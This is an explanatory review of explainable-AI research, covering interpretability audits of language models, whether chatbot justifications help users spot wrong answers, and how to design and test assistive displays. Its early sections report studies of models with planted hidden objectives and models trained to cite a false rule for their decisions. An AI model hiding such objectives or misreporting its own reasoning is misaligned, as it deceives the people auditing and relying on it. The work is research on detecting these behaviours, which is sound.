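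That auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B, prompted to stand in for a person. The result shows that a reader can miss most of what an explanation contains, but it doesn't establish how much a human auditor would gain. People might interpret the features better or trust a misleading label more readily.

White-box methods can look much stronger in other tests. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. Features that named the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the researchers produced the ranking by comparing transcripts that displayed the objective with transcripts that did not. An auditor who has no suspicion yet can't make that comparison. The engineer had much the same difficulty with the hospital tag.

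### When the model's own account is missing or false

An auditor can also ask the model why it did something. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when internal tools add anything to the model's answer. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different information.

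An AI agent saw ten decisions by a model and tried to predict the rest. The table shows its average accuracy with different kinds of extra help. RelP is a refined attribution method related to plain gradients. The last row shows the accuracy of a simple program used instead of the agent.

| Help beyond the ten decisions | No explanation learned | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
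| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP attribution | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Vote among possible decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful, but was worse than no assistance when they weren't. Attributions helped in all three situations. The other internal tools mostly reflected which piece of information they were reading, such as the car's color, rather than whether the rule used it. This is a good case for a model explanation because the auditor is asking about the model and can't trust its own account.

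The benefit was still modest. RelP made the agent much better at naming the information that mattered, but as with the foxes, knowing where to look was not enough. Predicting a decision also requires knowing the cutoffs, such as how old a car can be before the answer changes. The voting program listed decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a majority vote. On models with false explanations, it did nearly as well as RelP without looking inside the models. But its design relied on the fact that the hidden rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know.

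### Behavior that nobody planted

A planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behavior from models responding to mostly real user prompts and investigated its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, parameter names caused the model Gemma to misread code that generates random numbers. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the two parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

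The researchers then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. The agent could consult sparse autoencoders or one of two tools that describe a model's internal numbers in words. All three had been useful in earlier auditing games, but none helped here. In tests on 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, a score for separating true claims from false ones changed by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero.

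Karvonen and colleagues think the difference lies in what an auditor has to find. A planted behavior often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. When Gemma misreads code, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor has to recognize it as the cause. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the link between them. One tool's output contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

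Defenders of such tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting ideas for an auditor to check. The researchers looked at four published cases in which one of the tools had supplied the idea. They gave two older language models only a description of the behavior, and both usually named the published cause within three guesses. Four cases can't settle the matter, but the tool may have contributed less than the original accounts implied.

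In these experiments, anyone with access to the model could have edited the prompt and watched what happened, for $1 to $2 per full investigation. Internal tools would be more valuable where no clean edit exists, such as for finding out whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognized a test. But a tool's answers are also hard to check in those cases, so its record on checkable questions is one of the few reasons an auditor could have to trust it.

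### Judging explanations by the actions they allow

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper at ICML 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a standard for all interpretability research. They call research actionable if its findings about a model guide decisions with some purpose outside interpretability itself, and they judge it on two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely the research specifies an action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, while instructions someone could carry out score high. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something worthwhile.

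One of their examples of research that does well on both is a 2025 study that extracted chess concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero. The concepts were new to human players and could be taught to grandmasters. As with the leaves, the person wants to learn what the model has discovered, so the explanation has to include the model.

Another of their examples, Anthropic's use of internal tools in a safety audit of its model Claude, is harder to accept as well validated. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used those tools on questions with no available ground truth and therefore hedged most of its findings.

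Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want comparisons with ordinary alternatives, such as better prompts or further training, and tests with people when the aim is to help people decide. The auditing studies show why these comparisons matter. Sparse autoencoders raised an agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, which is a large gain, but prompts raised it to 15.

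Some researchers fear that such a standard will crowd out understanding. In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh distinguishes learning how a model works from improving a chosen measure. Researchers who study a model's internals, yogesh argues, take on extra work and then have to compete with black-box methods that avoid it. Work that does best on the measure survives whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The post criticizes a similar program at Google DeepMind, but the objection also applies to the ICML paper. David Bau, a computer scientist who has defended curiosity-driven research, adds that nobody can yet tell which techniques will be useful.

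The ICML paper answers that exploratory work remains necessary and need not lead to action right away. It calls for the field to keep track of practical results without rejecting everything that lacks them. This addresses Bau's point but only part of yogesh's, which is about what happens once reviewers and funders start judging work by its practical results. A basic study of how networks represent concepts could lose its funding to a slightly better monitoring tool, even if everyone agreed in principle that both were valuable.

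The case for the standard is much stronger for someone choosing a tool for an audit. An auditor needs information about the model, so a tool that supplies anything else will fail, however well designed. But information about the model may not be enough. The fox maps provided it, and people predicted the model's answers no better with them. The auditor should ask for evidence that the tool has helped someone with a similar task, and that editing the input or asking more questions would not have worked as well.

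## When a language model explains its answer in words, does the explanation help the user?

A language model usually adds a few sentences of reasons when it answers a factual question, so chatbot users, unlike auditors, get explanations without having to look for them. Explanations of this kind seemed to help the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial, though perhaps only by making correct advice more convincing. Because a model can give equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, whether its explanations help depends heavily on what readers do when the answer is wrong.

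### Reasoning, justification and sources

Three kinds of text can accompany an answer, and they are easy to confuse:

| Text | Where it comes from | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model writes it before the answer, and the answer depends on it | Mainly the model, which tends to answer more accurately after writing it |
| Justification | A model writes it to argue that an answer is right, usually after producing the answer | A reader who can judge the argument |
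| Supporting material | Links, quotations or marked passages point to something outside the model's own argument | A reader who is willing to check it |

Unlike SHAP values, none of these explanations is a calculation of what influenced the output. A reasoning trace comes closest, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several studies in which traces did not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary, not the trace itself.

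Readers can't always tell from the style whether a text is a reasoning trace or a justification. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used a justification that read like a trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro's original reasoning was too long for participants to read, so the researchers used a prompt to turn it into three reasons for the final decision, told in the first person as if the writer were "figuring things out in the moment".

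### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a justification does not report how the model produced its answer:

1. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts one word after another, just as it did to produce the answer.
2. A real account of how the answer arose would have to draw on the training data, the model's parameters or the internal numbers behind the answer.
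3. If the model cannot consult these while writing, its explanation cannot report them.

Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation is still just more predicted text. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

The "if" in step 3 matters because, in most current language models, internal numbers computed for earlier words feed into the prediction of later ones, so some information about how the model reached its answer may be available. A model can also learn to describe itself accurately, as some of Zhong and colleagues' small models did, but a user can't tell from the text alone whether it has.

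Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. (This is a different Kim from the one who led the document-matching experiment.) Nine of the 16 assumed its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers.

Sarkar illustrates the harm with the case of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases.

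Sarkar still thinks that justifications can be useful, because users seldom need to know how the model works. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and can check an explanation against the formula. Sarkar therefore proposes that a chatbot asked to explain its answer should state that it can't explain its own behavior, then offer arguments for and against the answer.

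### Does reasoning that helps a model help its readers?

Text that makes a model more accurate may be hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text for both purposes. The task was to answer questions about which facts in a short list were true at the same time. The researchers trained four small language models on up to 3,798 such questions with correct answers, and varied the reasoning that went with each answer:

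- full traces written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model;
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words;
- explanations that another model wrote afterwards;
- short traces from a program that picks out the relevant facts, so the reasoning is always correct.

On 950 new questions, three of the four models were most accurate after training on the full R1 traces. The program's traces were among the least effective.

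The researchers then showed the texts to 100 people, 25 for each kind. Everyone saw five questions with answers and reasoning, and rated the reasoning and the effort of following it from 1 to 5:

| | Full R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow step by step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
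| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The kind of text that worked best for training was also the worst to read. A trace can therefore be useful for training a model without being clear to a person, though four kinds of text are too few to show that clear reasoning is generally bad for training. The ratings don't show which text would help someone catch a mistake, because participants didn't have to judge whether the answers were right.

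### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues asked people to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could rarely solve the problems. Each saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

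| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Justification of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The last row is close to Sarkar's proposal, without the disclaimer. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The one-sided justification led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers about as often with a full trace as without one, which doesn't support their conclusion that full traces also persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right.

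Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is a difference of about seven answers and could easily be due to chance. Presenting arguments on both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

The best kind of text may also depend on the reader. People who thought they could solve a problem with more time judged correctly 64.0% of the time when shown arguments on both sides, and 47.4% when shown only the answer. People who said they already knew the answer did better when shown only the answer (80.0%) than when shown arguments on both sides (61.5%), though this group was small.

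Participants said that the one-sided justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full trace, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications after R1 had finished. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Feeling that they understood the reasoning was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

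### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment with 308 US adults. The questions each had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw responses from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each response came with an explanation, three web links, both or neither.

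| Theta's response | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| With links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, but adding an explanation to them removed most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

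The links led to real and relevant pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Part of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click links.

Which response is best overall depends on how often the assistant is right. If that fraction is $p$, and people would react to a better assistant as they did to Theta, their expected accuracy is

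$$\text{links only: } 0.734\,p + 0.318\,(1-p) \qquad \text{both: } 0.799\,p + 0.231\,(1-p)$$

Links alone are better if $p$ is below about 0.57, and links with an explanation are better above that. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people would be correct in 69% of cases with links alone and 74% with both. A designer who looked only at this average would add the explanation, even though it makes users more likely to accept the assistant's wrong answers. As with the fake hotel reviews, an explanation can raise the average merely by persuading users.

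Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by accident in three particular questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will have fewer of these clues that an answer is wrong.

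### Highlighting the facts an answer uses

Supporting material can also come from the user's own question. In *HoT*, a language model repeats the question with the key facts tagged, then tags the parts of its answer that use those facts. Users see each fact and the text that uses it highlighted in matching colors. The researchers tested this on 63 students, who each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, in at most two minutes each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same text without them.

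| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62.4 | 47.3 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights cut the time people took by a quarter but made them much worse at catching mistakes. Accuracy rose 5.7 points when the model was right and fell 17.4 points when it was wrong, so the highlights would raise overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, that threshold rises to about 94%.

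The colors resemble the task-specific highlights in the document-matching experiment, where finding the matching detail was nearly enough to answer the question. But in an arithmetic problem, a highlighted number shows only that the model copied the number from the question. The model may then have used the number incorrectly, and the highlights may have made people less likely to check for that.

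Other formats make the steps easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people looked for errors in a language model's solutions to math problems. They detected 73.5% of the errors with ordinary written reasoning, 80.6% with an interactive version of the text, 82.5% with an interactive program and 85.6% with an interactive graph. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people followed fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to check.

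### Can users simply ask for what they need?

Users can ask a chatbot for the explanation they need, so it may not have to be chosen in advance. The refused loan applicant can ask what to change, and the developer can ask what the model relies on. But this works only if users notice that they need something, know how to ask for it, and can use the reply.

A fluent explanation can stop users from noticing that an answer is wrong. In the experiment with Theta, far fewer people wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer when it came with an explanation.

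*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation in a real conversation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. Some of the others may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it. The chatbots appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of their answers but included a web address in only 1.33%. Both figures are rough, because the program that detected such appeals made mistakes and the saved conversations had lost some links. Still, a user who reads that "research shows" something will often have no source to open, and asking "are you sure?" only produces another answer from the same model, as it did for the lawyer.

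Suggesting better questions may not help much either. In the interviews, Kim and colleagues had people repeat their tasks with a list of possible follow-ups, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people gave the same final answer as before. In the other three, they changed from a wrong answer to a right one. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the idea with conventional model explanations. Its 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could explore the explanations on a dashboard, while others could ask for them in conversation, with questions such as which features mattered most or what minimal change would reverse the prediction. The conversation improved people's understanding of the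 system somewhat and increased their trust in it. But both groups clearly relied too much on the AI, and the problem was worse when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that being able to explore so many explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

The people who most need help may also be the least able to describe their problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

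When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When they conversed with participants, they named one in 66% to 73% of cases. The participants then named one in less than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The groups did not clearly differ in deciding what to do.

The first loss occurred partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. People added more symptoms later in seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

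The second loss came after the models had given useful information. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and people had to work out which ones. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

All three models are now old, and a newer one might ask more of the right questions itself. That could help a great deal, but the user would then no longer be the one who has to know what to ask. Someone would have to build or train the model to find out what this kind of user tends to leave out, and test whether it succeeds with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted how people would do.

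## How should an assistive tool be specified, built and tested?

If designers can't rely on users to ask for what they need, they have to find out in advance. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes a separate step in which the designer establishes what a task requires and uses the answer to guide the choice of algorithm. The same order suits tools that don't explain a model.

### Seven questions about an editor's decision

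The example here is Kim and colleagues' original problem, in which a journal editor chooses three reviewers from a list sorted by affinity score. Some of the answers below, including the time limit and the costs, are invented. A real designer would get these answers by watching editors work and asking the journal what goes wrong.

| Question | Answer for this editor |
|---|---|
| Who is the user? | An editor who knows the paper's broad field but not every method in it |
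| What is the decision? | Which three of ten candidates to invite |
| What does the user already see? | The paper, the candidates' names and affinity scores, and links to their publications |
| What is missing? | Which parts of the paper each candidate could judge, and the evidence for this |
| How much time is there? | Ten minutes per paper |
| What does each error cost? | Inviting an unsuitable reviewer costs five times as much as passing over a suitable one |
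| What would count as failure? | Editors choose no more suitable reviewers than they do now, or need more than ten minutes |

The list resembles Guo and colleagues' formal decision tasks but adds a time limit and a definition of failure. Writing down that definition before the test makes it harder for a designer to fall back on satisfaction ratings if performance is poor.

Working out what is missing usually takes the most effort. *MERIT* describes a paper that introduces a new policy-optimization algorithm (a way of training a model through rewards) and tests it on instruction-following benchmarks. A benchmark specialist and an optimization expert may get similar affinity scores for this paper, though the optimization expert can better judge its main contribution. The editor could learn this from the candidates' publications, but has only a minute for each candidate.

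The editor may also need to know whether a score is based on the right publications. For example, a candidate could get a high score because of papers by someone with the same name. Stelmakh et al. warn that the automatically built reviewer profiles in their dataset may be inaccurate, and that this may account for some of the errors they found in matching algorithms.

The error costs determine how sure the editor should be before inviting someone. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate is suitable, $c_u$ the cost of inviting an unsuitable reviewer and $c_s$ the cost of passing over a suitable one. Inviting the candidate has the lower expected cost if

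$$p > \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_s}$$

When inviting an unsuitable candidate is five times as bad as missing a suitable one, the threshold is 5/6, or 83%. On LR-Bench, a test collection of papers and reviewers, *MERIT*'s language model was right about 62% of the time when it judged a candidate suitable. That verdict would not justify an invitation by itself, so the tool should give the editor a way to check it. If candidates were scarce and the ratio were five to three, the threshold would fall to 62.5%, and the verdict alone would almost be enough.

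### What the editor could see

The designer can now compare the possible displays:

| Display | What it adds | When it would suit this editor |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the affinity score | The words or publications that raised the score | When checking whether a score is based on the wrong papers |
| Retrieved evidence | Publications that show each kind of expertise the paper calls for | When deciding whether a candidate is suitable |
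| Comparison between candidates | Expertise that one candidate has and another lacks | When choosing between people with similar scores |
| Nothing extra | No further reading | When the choice is easy or the editor knows the candidates |

A faithful explanation of the benchmark specialist's score might highlight words about instruction following. The editor would learn why the score was high, but not whether the specialist could judge the new algorithm.

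*MERIT* supplies a way to organize more useful evidence. For its training, a language model wrote a rubric for each paper, listing three to six kinds of expertise and marking one or two of them as core. A candidate counts as suitable if their publications show at least one core kind and one other. Here is how an editor's screen might use such a rubric, with invented candidates:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
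|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity score | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Policy optimization (core) | None found | 3 papers | 1 paper, from 2014 |
| Training language models | 1 paper | 2 papers | None found |
| Instruction-following benchmarks | 4 papers | None found | 2 papers |

Reviewer A has the highest score, but the search found no core expertise. Reviewers B and C both meet *MERIT*'s rule. The editor can open C's one paper on policy optimization and decide whether work from 2014 is still relevant. The editor may also see that A would make a good third reviewer alongside two people who can judge the algorithm. A rule that assesses candidates one at a time would miss this.

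This display combines retrieved evidence with a comparison. The comparison makes it easy to ignore whatever all the candidates share, such as the general opening sentences that Kim and colleagues' R2P2 tool sometimes matched. "None found" is more accurate than "none" because the profile may be incomplete.

Highlights made no clear difference on the easy questions in the news experiment, so the editor's tool could keep the table closed until the editor asks for it. Opening it automatically when scores are close would catch some hard cases but miss those where an unsuitable candidate scores far above the others.

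### Filtering an explanation by what matters to the user

Sometimes the specification will call for a less cluttered model explanation. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang et al., 2023) proposes filtering feature attributions by what users care about. People indicate which features matter to them in a small set of examples, and a simple model learns from their answers to predict which features would matter to them in new cases. The display then grays out the rest, so the user can still see that those features influenced the model.

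The right filter depends on the user's purpose. Lai and colleagues suggest *relevance* for a loan officer assessing an application, *changeability* for an applicant who wants to reapply, and *abnormality* for an engineer looking for faults. The wrong one could hide the most important information. For the husky classifier that relied on snow, a relevance filter would gray out the snow, because people know it has nothing to do with the breed. But the students judging that classifier needed to notice the snow.

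Lai and colleagues tested relevance filters in two online experiments. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI, and LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced the AI's answer. The AI was generally right about 85% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

In the first experiment, with 118 people, participants in two of the three groups supplied the input for their own filters. One group wrote down words they considered relevant, while the other agreed or disagreed with words the AI had highlighted. Neither filter significantly improved accuracy over unfiltered highlights, and both groups found the task more mentally demanding, but they still rated the AI as more useful. People who wrote their own lists supplied an average of only 11 different words, mostly positive, compared with 52 in the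 other group. Their filters often grayed out informative words such as "best".

The second experiment spared its 161 participants this work by using one filter for everybody, trained on the majority opinions of people in the first experiment. With randomly drawn reviews, it helped considerably:

| | All highlights | Filtered highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

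Two other groups in this experiment saw the same 20 reviews as in the first experiment. In these groups, accuracy was slightly lower with the filter than without it, though not significantly. So the benefit seems to depend heavily on which cases people see. It would also be smaller in normal use, where the AI is wrong less often. If people behaved as in the table and the AI were right 85.2% of the time, the filter would raise their accuracy from about 88% to 91%.

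No group saw the AI's answer without highlights, so the filter may have made the highlights helpful or only removed some of the harm they were doing. When the AI was wrong, the filter raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. This worked because ordinary readers know which words express an opinion about a film. A filter built from the views of people who don't know the task might remove the wrong words.

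A filter also can't add anything. If the matching program in the volcano example ignored the river, no filter could bring it back.

### Qualities that people want for different uses

A specification can also state what qualities an explanation should have. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers to rate the importance of 12 qualities for several uses, from 1 to 5. The experts considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, while the online workers all considered an AI that helps with personal investments. These are some of the combined averages:

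| Quality of the explanation | Support for a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Is open about its own limits | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Is faithful to the model | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Is easy to understand | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Helps the user decide what to do next | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Covers everything the AI uses | 3.34 | 4.28 |

The largest difference is in completeness. An auditor who misses one prohibited feature may approve an illegal model, whereas someone making a single decision has less use for a full list of features. The groups also disagreed about how to fit an explanation to its user. For decision support, experts rated explanations that can answer follow-up questions highest, while the online workers ranked them seventh.

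The survey was small, and it recorded opinions about imagined situations instead of measuring performance. Every question was about explanations, so respondents couldn't say they preferred a different kind of help. For the editor, the ratings are a reason to show uncertainty and gaps in the evidence, and to worry less about listing everything that affected a score.

### Screening candidates without people

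A designer may end up with more possible displays than there is money to test. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced SimEvals, which use a machine-learning model as a stand-in for the user:

1. Collect cases with known right answers, and write down exactly what a user would see in each.
2. Train a separate model for each display to give the right answer from that information.
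3. Test each model on new cases, and prefer the displays whose models do best.

Chen and colleagues compared such simulations with people's performance. In one task, participants judged whether increasing a certain feature would increase a model's output. In another, they judged whether the model's training data contained a particular error, in which the average age had replaced some people's real ages. For each display, 20 online workers practiced on 15 questions and then answered 15 more. A GAM adds up a separate effect for each feature, so its explanations come from the model's own structure.

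| Explanation | Effect of a feature: simulation | Effect of a feature: people | Error in the data: simulation | Error in the data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulations correctly identified LIME as the best explanation method for the first task and SHAP and GAM as the best for the second. The best method depended on the task, which is a good reason not to choose one by its general reputation. But people did much worse than the simulations, and Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between simulations may not carry over to people.

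For the editor, the designer could train one model to predict a reviewer's suitability from the affinity score alone, and another from the score and the evidence table. If the table didn't improve the predictions, the search for evidence would probably need more work before editors tried it. But a useful table could also fail this test. A model that can read every publication in full might gain nothing from a table that saves a person an hour of reading, because, like Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner, it already has the information and doesn't get tired.

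#### Simulating qualities instead of methods

SimEvals can show that LIME is better than SHAP for a task but not why, so the designer has to start again with the next task. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore simulate the effects of properties. They look for the attribution $w$ that has a chosen property and is otherwise as faithful as possible. For a model $f$ with a numerical output, this means solving

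$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \text{ near } x}\Bigl[\bigl(f(x') - w \cdot x'\bigr)^2\Bigr] \quad \text{where } w \text{ has the chosen property}$$

The expression measures how badly a linear formula with weights $w$ reproduces the model's output for cases close to $x$. The chosen property could be *sparsity*, meaning that few features get nonzero weights, or *robustness*, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations.

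The simulated user is a decision tree that checks at most two conditions in a row and works with rounded numbers. One version imitates a hurried person by combining only the two largest attributions with the input. The researchers then tested the simulation's predictions on 156 people in games about the health of imaginary aliens, a subject on which nobody has prior knowledge.

The simulation predicted 17 differences between explanations. Seven appeared among all participants, 13 appeared among the better half of each group, and none was in the opposite direction. For example, the most faithful explanations were best for detecting whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. But each group had only about ten people, and counting only the better performers overstates the match. The researchers picked settings in which the simulation predicted a difference, so the study provides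 little evidence of how often the simulation would miss one.

The results were weaker for hurried users. The simulation predicted that sparse explanations would be best under time pressure, but none of the predicted differences was significant across all participants in that condition. This would be a serious gap in the evidence for a tool meant for an editor with ten minutes.

A simulation can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. The simulation predicted that robust explanations would be best for judging how a change would affect an alien's risk score, and people tended to do well with them. But many of these people had ignored the explanations and worked out rules from the practice examples. The researchers suggest that explanations were easier to ignore when they never changed.

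Neither method can show whether a layout will confuse people, whether a confident tone will persuade them, or whether they will stop reading after the third candidate. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that simulations cannot yet replace people, partly because they leave out cognitive biases. Simulations are useful for rejecting displays that lack the necessary information.

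### Choosing a realistic task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation, which cost less as they move further from real use:

| Level | Who does what | Example for the editor's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Editors choose reviewers for papers |
| Human-grounded | Other people do a simpler task | Students match abstracts to researchers |
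| Functionally grounded | A computer measures a property, with no people | A program checks whether the retrieved papers are on the right topic |

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that each level should inform the others. A simpler measure is a good substitute only if someone has shown that it tracks performance in the real task. They also recommend comparing a tool with explanations written by people. For the editor, this could be a short note on each candidate from a colleague who knows the field. If the note helped much more than the table, the designer would know that the table still lacked something.

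Testing a tool on a simpler task can produce the wrong result if the task changes what people pay attention to. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted whether an AI would say that a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. In the actual task, 102 people judged this themselves, most with the AI's help. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognized.

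People who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar meals (62%), while those who judged the food preferred the ingredient lists (63%). A designer who had run only the proxy task of predicting the AI's answers would have chosen the display that real users liked less. That display might still have been the better choice, because when the AI was wrong, people judging the food were right 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, there was no significant difference. Neither the proxy task nor the users' preferences were therefore a reliable basis for choosing a display.

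Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, whereas people with a decision to make could skip them. This criticism applies less to Kim and colleagues' news task, in which participants could ignore the highlights.

Even asking people to think aloud may change the result. When 11 people thought aloud while judging the food, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. With so few people this could be chance, but it is a reason to interview editors separately from the performance trials.

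### Choosing the comparison groups

The meal experiment also shows why the control group should still see the model's output. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers alone and 74% with its answers and explanations. Without the answers-only group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 percentage points instead of 6.

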